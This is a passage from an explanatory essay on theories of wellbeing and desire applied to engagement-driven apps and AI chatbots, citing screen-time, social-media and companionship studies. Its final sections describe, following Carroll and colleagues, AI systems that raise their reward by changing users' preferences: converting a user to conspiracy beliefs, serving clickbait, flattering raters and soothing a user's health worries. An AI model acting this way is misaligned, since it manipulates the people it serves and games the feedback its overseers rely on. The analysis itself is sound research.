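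Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so this comparison shows that a warm AI did no more good than a cold one, but not whether talking to an AI did any good at all. To test that, Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with the single-session group. People who had discussed policy for a month ended in better emotional health than that group, but people who had discussed their own problems did not. The groups may have differed in other ways. However, assignment within the main trial was random, and there too people who talked about their problems ended slightly worse off emotionally than people who talked about policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations mostly took up time that people could have used better, rather than harming them.

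The evidence for a split between liking and wanting is weaker than the headline result suggests. The trial measured separation distress with a single question, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. People are also normally sad when something they liked ends, and 93 percent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. The researchers paid participants to attend, so we can't infer from attendance how often they would have returned unprompted. Four weeks of short, supervised conversations are weak evidence about a lonely person who talks to a companion app late into the night. The trial does show that an AI's lead in appeal can shrink by more than half while its users become sadder about losing it, and a company that saw only the growing sadness might conclude that its product was improving.

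### Habit and self-control

Researchers have to watch ordinary use to learn what people do when nobody pays them to turn up. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded which app was on the screen. They tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means using something today makes you want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means you use more today than you would have chosen in advance. The difference matters because a habit can be harmless. Someone who practises the piano daily will probably want to play more next month, and may be pleased about it.

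To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than the other participants did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Since they were no longer being paid to cut back, using the apps less had probably weakened their desire for them.

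To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't override it immediately. Though nobody paid them to, 78 percent of those given the tool set limits that constrained their use, and kept those limits to the end. Someone who trusts herself to stop on time has no use for such a tool. Use in the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, and on average people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

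The researchers then built a model to work out what the two forces do together. Habit accumulates as a stock that each period's use tops up:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the habit carries over. Temptation enters as a bonus on use. When the moment comes, people choose as if they were maximising

value as judged in advance + γ × use

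where a larger γ means a stronger temptation. Someone with γ = 0 sticks to her plan. The limits suggest that temptation directly adds about 22 minutes a day. Those minutes also feed the habit, which raises use the next week, which feeds the habit again. Once this settles down, the model puts the total at 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

This 31 percent is an average from a model and depends on assumptions such as a straight-line relation between price and use. The participants volunteered in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. *Digital addiction*, a policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), adds that short video has grown greatly since they ran the experiment. It also reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day in 22 percent of participants and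 for more than 100 minutes in 13 percent. If the average applied to Nadia, about 37 of her 120 minutes would be more than she would have chosen beforehand, but she could easily be in either of those groups.

None of this shows that people dislike the extra minutes. The experiment compares what people choose in the moment with what they would have chosen in advance, and someone can enjoy a second slice of cake that she had planned to refuse. Paying participants to cut down raised their overall wellbeing score by 0.09 standard deviations, but the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Allcott and colleagues note that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it.

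They also suggest a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so viewing time alone can't distinguish them. But people who know about a feature will want to leave themselves more time for the app next week if it's engaging, and to restrict themselves if it's addictive. To help find out which kind autoplay is for Nadia, the designers could ask her on Sunday whether she wants the next video to start by itself on Monday night.

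### Which wants count?

Desire theories of wellbeing may seem to imply that a system benefits a person when it makes her want more of something and then supplies it, whether she likes it or not. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends a desire theory that avoids this conclusion. He argues that only *genuine attraction* to a thing matters for wellbeing, and that *behavioural* desire, the mere disposition to pursue it, does not.

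He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from a depressed friend who needs company. He goes, with a sinking heart. He chose freely, so in the behavioural sense he most wanted to make the visit. Yet he would naturally say that he didn't want to go at all. Both descriptions seem true, which suggests that "want" has two meanings.

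Heathwood argues for counting only attraction mainly because doing so gives more believable results in cases where the simple theory goes wrong. The best known is Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who is in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy the music or look forward to it. If behavioural desires counted, each radio he turned on would make his life a little better, which is absurd. Heathwood says much the same of an addictive drug that Parfit imagined. He also draws on the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that nothing can be good for a person if it leaves her entirely cold. A person can have a behavioural desire for something that leaves her entirely cold.

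One might object that this excludes too much, because a dispassionate being that plays chess to win but finds nothing appealing still seems to do better if it wins. Heathwood thinks we only say so because we picture someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. He says winning wouldn't benefit a being that truly didn't mind losing.

Heathwood argues that a theory's being easy to measure is no sign that it's true, in reply to economists who prefer behavioural desire because choices reveal it. The same reply applies to engagement, since Nadia could be opening the app every night like someone hurrying to a favourite café or like Radio Man.

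The philosopher's behavioural desire differs from the psychologist's wanting. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they thought worthless had a behavioural desire without attraction. But an intense craving is wanting in the psychologist's sense, and Heathwood counts it as genuine attraction. The sadness that Kirk's participants reported is also a feeling about the AI, unlike Radio Man's twitch. So Heathwood can't set aside everything the participants wanted as irrelevant to their wellbeing.

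He can still say that some of the users got less than they hoped for. He discusses a man who takes a drug hoping to feel relaxed, but feels nothing. The man was attracted by the relaxation, so taking the drug didn't satisfy his real desire. Similarly, if people talk to a chatbot to feel understood but feel less understood each week, they are getting less of what attracted them. I think the most useful thing his theory adds to the trial is a reason to ask what the users hoped to get from the conversations and whether they got it.

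The screen-time experiment is harder for Heathwood. He describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a month fighting intense cravings. Not smoking doesn't appeal to the man, but he does it because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer, so his resolve is a behavioural desire and his craving is the genuine attraction. Heathwood concludes that the month was bad for the man, however much it benefits him later, and that he would have been better off smoking if he had died of something unrelated when the month ended.

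A phone user can be in the same position as the smoker. On Sunday she calmly sets a limit of 30 minutes, but when the limit cuts her off on Tuesday, she badly wants to go on. Allcott and colleagues treat her temptation on Tuesday as a distortion and count the extra use as a loss, worth roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks. On Heathwood's view, her longing on Tuesday counts in itself and her calm resolve on Sunday doesn't, so some of the 48 minutes that the economists class as a self-control problem might be good for the people who spend them.

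I doubt that this refutes Heathwood, because he can say that limits benefit people in other ways. Most people set limits because they want something else, such as to sleep or to get through a chapter without checking their phones, and those things can attract them as strongly as the feed does. Participants with limits did report losing less sleep and using their phones less mindlessly. Mindless use may not attract people at all, in which case Heathwood and the economists can agree that losing it does no harm. But his theory implies that a limit is good for someone only if it leads to something that appeals to her more. If Nadia's app locks at nine and she spends the next hour just wishing it would open, then on his theory keeping to her plan has so far done her no good.

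The origin of an attraction also makes no difference in Heathwood's test. He counts desires that aren't autonomous as well as those that are, so a taste the app trained into Nadia counts as much as one she developed on her own.

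## Satisfied preferences, moment by moment and over a life

If a taste that the app trained into Nadia counts as much as any other, the app's designers could improve her life by giving her new wants and then satisfying them. On the simplest preference-satisfaction account, they could do this without limit, because each strong want that is satisfied improves her life. Few defenders of such accounts are happy with this result. They have tried to avoid it by restricting which preferences count and changing how to add them up.

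### Letting people judge their own good

The best reason to hold a preference-satisfaction account is that it lets each person judge how good their own life is. The economist John Harsanyi called this idea preference autonomy. As Heathwood reports, Harsanyi thought a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for him. A woman who prefers a hard career to an easy one doesn't have to prove that it will bring her more pleasure, and nobody has to draw up a list of worthwhile careers.

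The account also handles Nozick's machine better than hedonism did, because someone who wants real friends doesn't get them in the machine, however convincing the simulation. Friendship and knowledge may seem good for everyone simply because almost everyone wants them.

Without restrictions, though, the account counts too many satisfied desires as benefits. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of the recovery. It's hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's life go better. Some desire theorists therefore count a desire only if the person is aware that it has come true. But suppose Nadia hates the idea of companies profiling her and never learns that the app does it. The restricted account implies that the profiling doesn't harm her,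 and that a husband's affair doesn't harm a wife who never finds out.

### Informed wants and actual choices

People can also want things that are bad for them. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. On an *informed-preference* account, what is good for him is what he would want if he fully grasped the facts, which probably wouldn't include the pie. In Nadia's case, one of those facts might be that half an hour on the app usually turns into two hours.

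The philosopher James Griffin pointed out a problem with defining a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. He might well want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. A common fix is to ask what the informed person would want for her uninformed self. But she might despise her uninformed self and wish her harm. If we stipulate that she wants only what is good for that self, we are using the idea of a person's good to define it.

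The account is also hard to apply, because nobody can consult Nadia's fully informed self and somebody has to guess what she would say. The designers of her app have plenty of data for a guess, but they also have a financial reason to conclude that she would want more video. If the guess were left to them, they would be judging Nadia's good, when the account's appeal was that she judges it herself.

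Heathwood prefers to keep people's actual desires and count the effects on their later ones. Eating the pie is good in itself for someone who badly wants it, but it makes him ill, which frustrates many of his later desires, such as going on a hike. In *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Heathwood (2005) defends actual desires against several similar objections, including one about artificially aroused desires. On this approach, satisfying the wants that the app creates in Nadia counts in its favour, and frustrating her other wants in the process counts against it.

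Researchers can study what people want by watching their choices (*revealed preferences*) or asking them (*stated preferences*). Economists have usually trusted choices more, because people can answer a question without giving anything up. But a choice only shows how someone ranks the options they have. Suppose Nadia's friends now spend their evenings on the app as well. When she opens it, she shows that she prefers it to sitting alone, but not that she prefers it to an evening with her friends, which is no longer an option. Researchers could ask her about that evening in a survey, though she might answer carelessly or give the answer that sounds respectable.

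### An injection every morning

Parfit invented a case to test whether we can simply add up satisfied desires. In it, he offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and he will supply all you need. The desire isn't painful if you meet it promptly, and the injection gives you no pleasure. Otherwise you spend your days as you do now. Parfit supposes that you would rather not become an addict and would always regret it, but that this regret would be weaker than your desire each morning.

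To see what adding up implies, score each satisfied desire by adding its strength and each frustrated one by subtracting it. Say that your ordinary desires bring you 40 points a day, the morning desire has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3:

- Without the drug: 40 + 3 = 43
- With the drug: 40 + 10 − 3 = 47

If we add up satisfied preferences moment by moment, the addictive drug Parfit offers would improve your life by 4 points a day, or 1,460 a year, and a more addictive drug would improve it further. Yet hardly anyone would accept his offer.

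Accounts that add up desires in this way are *summative*. Parfit's alternative counts only *global* preferences, which are about part of your life considered as a whole, or about your whole life. The desire for this morning's injection is *local* because it concerns only one moment. If you compare the two lives as wholes, you prefer the one without the drug. The thousands of satisfied mornings don't count as separate gains in that comparison.

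Parfit reaches the same conclusion by considering a choice between fifty years of extremely good life and an endless life that is always just worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If an excellent year scores 100 and a drab one scores 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years, so on an additive account it is the better life, even for someone who would much prefer the fifty years. He concluded that global versions of the desire theory are more plausible than additive ones.

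Nadia's app satisfies many weak desires. If she watches 240 half-minute clips in two hours, and each satisfies a desire of strength 0.1 to see what comes next, the clips give her 24 points in total. Satisfying a desire of strength 20 to spend the evening with her friends would count for less, even if she thinks an evening with them is better.

### Objections to counting only global preferences

Many people live from day to day without forming a view about their lives as a whole. Animals and some people with mental disabilities can't form one. Their lives can still go well or badly, so an account that counts only global preferences leaves them out. A desire theorist could ask which life they would prefer if they could compare lives, but that brings back the difficulties with informed preferences.

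Another familiar proposal is to count only the desires a person wants to have. This excludes the addict's craving, but Heathwood objects that it also excludes all the desires of people who never think about their desires. A narrower rule would exclude only the desires a person wants to be rid of. That works for an addict who regrets his addiction, but not for one who has come to approve of it.

It also isn't obvious that a global preference should take priority over local ones whenever they conflict, as the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued. A man might prefer, on the whole, to live as a hermit, and then spend nearly every day of that life longing for company.

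Global preferences may not be about the person's own good. A mother might prefer a life of exhausting work that pays for her children's education to an easier life in which they leave school early. If the life she most prefers is by definition the best one for her, she hasn't sacrificed anything. On an additive account, as Heathwood points out, she can have made a sacrifice, because the outcome a person most prefers may give her less satisfaction than another she could have chosen. So the additive account is believable in the mother's case but not in the addict's, and the reverse is true of the global account.

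One can defend the additive account with Heathwood's distinction between attraction and merely behavioural desire, since nothing about the injection appeals to the addict. But the problem would return with a drug that made people long for their next dose.

### Does meeting a created preference do any good?

One could deny that acquiring a desire and having it satisfied is ever a gain. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, a view he calls *antifrustrationism*. On this view, a frustrated preference is still bad, so the best possible score is zero.

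This changes the verdict on the drug, which now makes you worse off. The morning desire and the injection that satisfies it add nothing to your score, and your frustrated wish not to be an addict subtracts 3. We can reach this verdict without appealing to your preferences about your life as a whole.

A *created preference* is one that a person wouldn't have had without the system that now satisfies it. If the app makes Nadia crave the next clip and then plays it, antifrustrationism implies that she is no better or worse off than if she had never craved it. But once she has the craving, it matters whether she can satisfy it, so removing the app tonight might leave her frustrated even though installing it did her no good. If designers point out how badly their users would miss the app, they have shown that removing it would hurt, but not that it ever helped anyone.

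Antifrustrationism can seem too severe about tastes that people are glad to have acquired. If a teenager learns to love jazz and then hears a lot of it, satisfying that new love does not in itself benefit her on this view. An antifrustrationist can reply that she already wanted to enjoy herself and not be bored, and that jazz keeps those older desires from being frustrated. Similarly, films about glassblowing could benefit Nadia by meeting a long-standing wish for something absorbing, while satisfying a craving for the next clip might not meet that wish.

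This reply doesn't help with another consequence. Someone who lives for ninety years and gets nearly everything she wants, with one disappointment, scores below zero. If she had never existed, there would have been no frustration, so judged by preferences alone, it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people will find that harder to believe than anything the additive account implies about drugs.

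*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, by Zinke, points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes kind. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might do well to interest her in painting or punk music. But Zinke also imagines a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her a maximally strong preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. She may object beforehand that she doesn't want anyone to interfere with her preferences, but the machine can delete that preference first.

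On an additive account, plugging in would be wonderful for her. Antifrustrationism avoids only part of this conclusion. It gives her passion about the fish no value, but deleting her unsatisfied preferences still raises her score, so a machine that left her wanting nothing would give her the maximum score. Zinke doubts that anyone can appeal to preference satisfaction alone to justify the seemingly sensible rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, which is a different value.

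### The pill that swaps attachments

The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a less fantastic case. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will replace all these attachments with desires that are easier to satisfy, including a desire to watch television. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the case to make the new life more respectable. In this version, Arneson takes the pill, leaves Sam and everyone else, and happily spends his time reading about science. He knows exactly what he has done, and his life goes better by every subjective measure.

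Global preferences can't settle this case as they settled Parfit's. The addict regrets his addiction, but Arneson will prefer his new life as a whole if he takes the pill and his old one if he doesn't.

Suppose his present desires have a total strength of 30, of which his life satisfies 28 and frustrates 2 because it often rains on the mountain. After the pill, his only desire is to read, which has a strength of 40 and which he can always satisfy. We also have to decide whether to ignore the desires he loses once they disappear or count them as frustrated because he wanted a future with Sam and didn't get it.

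| | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive, ignoring lost desires** | 28 − 2 = 26 | 40 |
| **Additive, counting lost desires** | 28 − 2 = 26 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| **Antifrustrationist, ignoring lost desires** | −2 | 0 |
| **Antifrustrationist, counting lost desires** | −2 | −30 |

Antifrustrationism alone doesn't protect Arneson's marriage. If we ignore the desires he loses, he should take the pill just to escape his disappointment about the weather. Counting lost desires also protects the marriage on an additive account, but he should still take the pill if his desire to read had a strength above 56. Only an antifrustrationist who counts lost desires can refuse every such pill, however intense the new satisfactions are.

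The essay defends a view close to this last one, on which we should care about satisfying the preferences people have but be neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. If Arneson would rather not take the pill, taking it is worse for him, and new satisfactions can't outweigh the loss. The political philosopher John Rawls had a related complaint about views on which Arneson should take it. He thought they reduce people to "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty in return for more satisfaction overall. Arneson's own conclusion was more cautious. He thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

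If the case for Nadia's evenings rests on desires that the app created, a defender needs the view in the first row of the table, or something like it. On the views in the other rows, satisfying those desires either adds nothing or has to make up for leaving her earlier desires unsatisfied.

### Using TikTok and wishing it away

Parfit and Arneson could stipulate what people prefer, but economists have to find out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which over a thousand American college students put a price on TikTok and Instagram.

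The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they said a computer would draw a payment at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it for deactivating her account if it was more than the minimum she had said she would accept. Asking for too much couldn't increase her payment, but it could lose her an offer she would have accepted.

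They then repeated the question, but told students that the researchers would also be offering other participants at their university money to quit. Finally, students considered a plan under which all the participants at their university, themselves included, would quit together. They could demand money to agree to the plan, or give up money to make it happen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief, restate the article's main figures for users:

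| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Average payment needed to quit alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Average payment needed if others also get an offer to quit** | $39 | $37 |
| **Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit** | $24 | $6 |
| **Share who would pay for everyone to quit** | 60% | 46% |
| **Share who would prefer a world without the platform** | 33% | 57% |

Non-users disliked the platforms more than users did. In the 2024 manuscript of their article, Bursztyn and colleagues report that non-users would pay an average of $65 for everyone else to quit TikTok and $39 for them to quit Instagram.

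It may look inconsistent to demand $55 to give something up and also offer $24 to be rid of it. But the two prices answer different questions. The first compares using TikTok with not using it while everyone else does. The second compares using it with a campus where nobody does. If we give the TikTok-free campus a value of zero, the average user's position is roughly this:

- Nobody on campus uses TikTok: $0
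- She uses it and so does everyone else: −$24
- Everyone else uses it and she doesn't: −$24 − $55 = −$79

She can't choose the first option on her own. She uses TikTok because losing $24 is better than losing $79, but she would still rather nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for her given what the others do, and they all end up worse off. Students can be caught in this trap without being confused or weak-willed.

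This undermines the common revealed-preference argument that a product must benefit the people who freely choose it. Their choice shows only that using it is better for them than going without while others use it. The trapped student differs from Parfit's addict because TikTok needn't have given her any new desire. She may always have wanted to keep up with her friends, and once they share their jokes and news on TikTok, she needs it to keep up.

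Students' explanations partly support this account. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, cited by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. But 33 percent of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, compared with 11 percent of the Instagram users. And when students ranked three scenarios, about a third of TikTok users said they would most like to quit while everyone else carried on. Anyone can quit alone, so the kind of trap Bursztyn and colleagues describe doesn't explain why these students hadn't done so, though poor self-control might.

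The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Users placed a positive value on the existence of map apps, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them.

The median Instagram user valued the app's presence on campus at $10, so the negative average reflects strong dislike among a minority. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for a month without it on campus, but only 33 percent would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many of them would welcome a break from TikTok that people they know also took, but wouldn't want to lose it for good.

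All these prices also depend on students taking the group plan seriously. The researchers said it would go ahead only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close at any of them. They acknowledge that their instructions may have been close to deceptive. Students in the second wave put the chance of reaching the target at about 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely didn't value the platforms more highly. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

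College students may fear missing out more than older adults, who may use the platforms more for information and entertainment. Nadia, who spends her evenings on the app mostly watching strangers' videos, may not be in a trap. The sample was also about two-thirds female, and the surveys took place during the summer break, when students see less of each other and may value social media more. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Still, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

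## When the system changes the preferences it satisfies

The man who supplies Parfit's addictive drug knows he is creating a desire in order to satisfy it. A video app can do much the same without anyone planning it. This requires only a score that depends on how users react and a training procedure that keeps adjusting the app to raise that score.

### How the loop works

Suppose Nadia's app happens to show her more short clips than usual this week. She gets used to their pace, and next week she watches them for slightly longer. The app records the extra minutes as a better score, and the next round of training shifts its ranking rule towards whatever preceded that score. The app then shows Nadia more short clips, she gets more used to them, and the cycle repeats.

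The training procedure can't distinguish between finding videos that suit Nadia's taste and making her taste easier to suit, so it reinforces both. This can happen even if no engineer wants her taste to change and the software has no representation of taste. Similarly, a gardener who replants seed from the beans that survive each winter will end up with hardier beans, even if he knows no genetics.

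Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. They start from the usual model of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In that model the system observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change. Their model has five parts:

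- **S**, the possible states of the world, such as the time of evening and the videos available
- **A**, the actions open to the system, such as playing a particular video
- **Θ**, the person's possible "cognitive states", where each state θ covers everything that affects her ratings, including her preferences, beliefs and moods
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given where both are now and what the system does
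- **Rθ(s, a, s′)**, the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what has just happened

An action can change θ, and when θ changes, so do the ratings. Two versions of Nadia may therefore rate the same evening differently, and "maximise her reward" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which version does the rating. With a feed trained on clicks and viewing time, the data settle this by default, since every reaction comes from the person as she is at that moment. Leaving out the states of the world, the system maximises

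Rθ₀(a₀) + Rθ₁(a₁) + Rθ₂(a₂) + …

up to some number of steps H, called the *horizon*. Carroll and colleagues call this total the *real-time reward*. It sounds like a fair way to serve somebody, because each moment is judged by the person living through it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. His ratings depend on which Bob is rating:

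| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Converted Bob** | −100 | 100 |

The first piece of conspiracy content costs the system 100, because natural Bob rates it. After that, converted Bob is doing the rating, and each further piece earns 100. The totals are:

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Convert him and carry on |
|---|---|---|
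| **1 step** | 10 | −100 |
| **2 steps** | 20 | 0 |
| **3 steps** | 30 | 100 |
| **10 steps** | 100 | 800 |

The system does best to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and to convert him immediately if it is longer. A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon, but that contradicts both these ratings and the main text.

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he has stopped being one. No course of action is best by both sets of ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this *normative ambiguity*.

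A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and say that conversion may be good for Bob, since he loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every step for years. The simple additive account of wellbeing implies this. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add ratings over time and compare the two Bobs' ratings on one scale. If natural Bob thinks a lifetime of conspiracy theories would be terrible, he could lower his rating below −100 until it outweighs all the later gains. But converted Bob could then raise his ratings too, and the model has no rule for when they should stop.

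In their most telling example against real-time reward, a person's earlier and later selves agree. In her ordinary state, she rates being left alone by the system 5 and being influenced by it 0. Once influenced, she rates them 25 and 20. In both states she prefers being left alone, by the same margin. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes her against the wishes she has both before and after the change, because the change raises her ratings. If Nadia's app lowered her standards so that she gave every video two extra points, its score would improve even though it had found her nothing better to watch.

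Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised. When energised, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired and won't like it. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. But the two cases have the same states, actions and ratings, so any formula that uses only those must give the same recommendation in both. Any difference between good and bad influence here must therefore depend on something that isn't in the model.

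### Looking further ahead, or less far

In Bob's case, influence is worthwhile only if the system's horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider a person with two possible cognitive states, in a world without chance, where the system can move her from the first state to the second but never back. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average rating from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal plan changes her, because any loss from changing her is temporary and the continuing gain eventually outweighs it.

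For instance, suppose the app has to spend 30 evenings on clips that Nadia rates 5 instead of 7 before her taste shifts, and that afterwards she rates her evenings 8. The shift costs 60 points and then gains one point an evening. The app breaks even on evening 90 and is ahead from then on. If the shift cost ten times as much, the app would need a longer horizon, but the theorem would still apply. (It doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone.)

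Designers can't solve the problem by having the system look only one step ahead, as the paper's clickbait case shows. A misleading headline gets a high rating now, but the disappointed reader then trusts the site less and rates everything lower. Say that honest news gets a rating of 5, clickbait gets 8, and a disillusioned reader gives 2 to whatever comes next. A system with a one-step horizon picks clickbait, because 8 is higher than 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait yields 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while ten pieces of honest news yield 50. A longer horizon makes the system take the loss of trust into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile, because a system that can plan over months might find strategies that take months to work, such as building up a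 habit.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote chose each item separately, without planning a sequence, but the quantity they predicted could still be long-term. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by how long it expected the whole viewing session to last, which depends on everything the viewer and the system do after the current video. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, record the sessions and retrain it on the new data, each round estimates the long-run results of the current way of choosing and then improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, the system ends up making the same choices as one built to plan over the whole session, even if the engineers never wrote any code for planning. Real predictions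 are noisy, though, and feeds also filter and reorder their items, so the proof doesn't establish how close a real system comes to this result.

### What researchers have observed

These results describe what would maximise a score, and a real system may never find the best strategy. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term influence in practice. They said that clickbait and flattery by chatbots were existing problems that their model would lead us to expect. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished replies. Since raters judge a reply after reading it, it can win by being better or by persuading them that it is better, for example by sounding authoritative or hiding a weakness. But flattery could also win because people have always enjoyed it, in which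 case the chatbot is satisfying an existing preference without changing what people want.

The chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing the full loop, in which a system changes people's preferences and is then retrained on their reactions. A month with a warmer AI left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but the researchers fixed the warmth in advance and did not retrain the model. The screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found evidence of habit formation, but it also covers only the change in preferences.

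To observe the whole loop, researchers could assign some users to a feed that keeps retraining on their reactions and others to a feed frozen on the first day. They would measure everyone's tastes outside the app, before and after, and check whether the retrained feed had changed tastes more, and in ways that made people easier to satisfy. A rise in viewing time wouldn't show this, because a feed that got better at serving fixed tastes would produce that too.

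Researchers would also have to decide what counts as no influence. Carroll and colleagues use a system that always does nothing as their baseline. That works for a personal trainer who can keep quiet, but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait case, they treat showing ordinary news as "doing nothing", and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For Nadia, the baseline could be the unranked catalogue of videos, but someone must still choose its order.

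### Which self should the system serve?

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. After a while, she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant didn't influence her, it's unclear which instruction it should follow.

Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than endlessly encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might be horrified and call this manipulation. The later Alice enjoys her meals and approves of the assistant's help, which is the same testimony that Nadia's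 defender relies on. But reassurance doesn't change what the food does to her health, and her satisfaction and approval don't show what that is.

Sticking to Alice's original wishes can't be the general rule for the assistant. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether a change of desire can be good for someone, explains why. If we judge a change by the desires a person had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake, because she will no longer pursue what she used to want. By that standard, children should never give up wanting to be astronauts. But if we judge a change by the desires she has afterwards, we favor desires that are easy to satisfy. A new desire to take up woodworking counts as better than a new desire to go to Mars, and a desire for whatever is already happening counts as better than either. The paper follows this reasoning to a device much like Zinke's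 preference adjustment machine.

Carroll and colleagues find another problem with serving a person's initial preferences. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that keeps judging its responses by his initial opinions will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. They call this *reward lock-in*.

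A system that serves a person's earliest self may still change that self. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the poet he has become suffers throughout.

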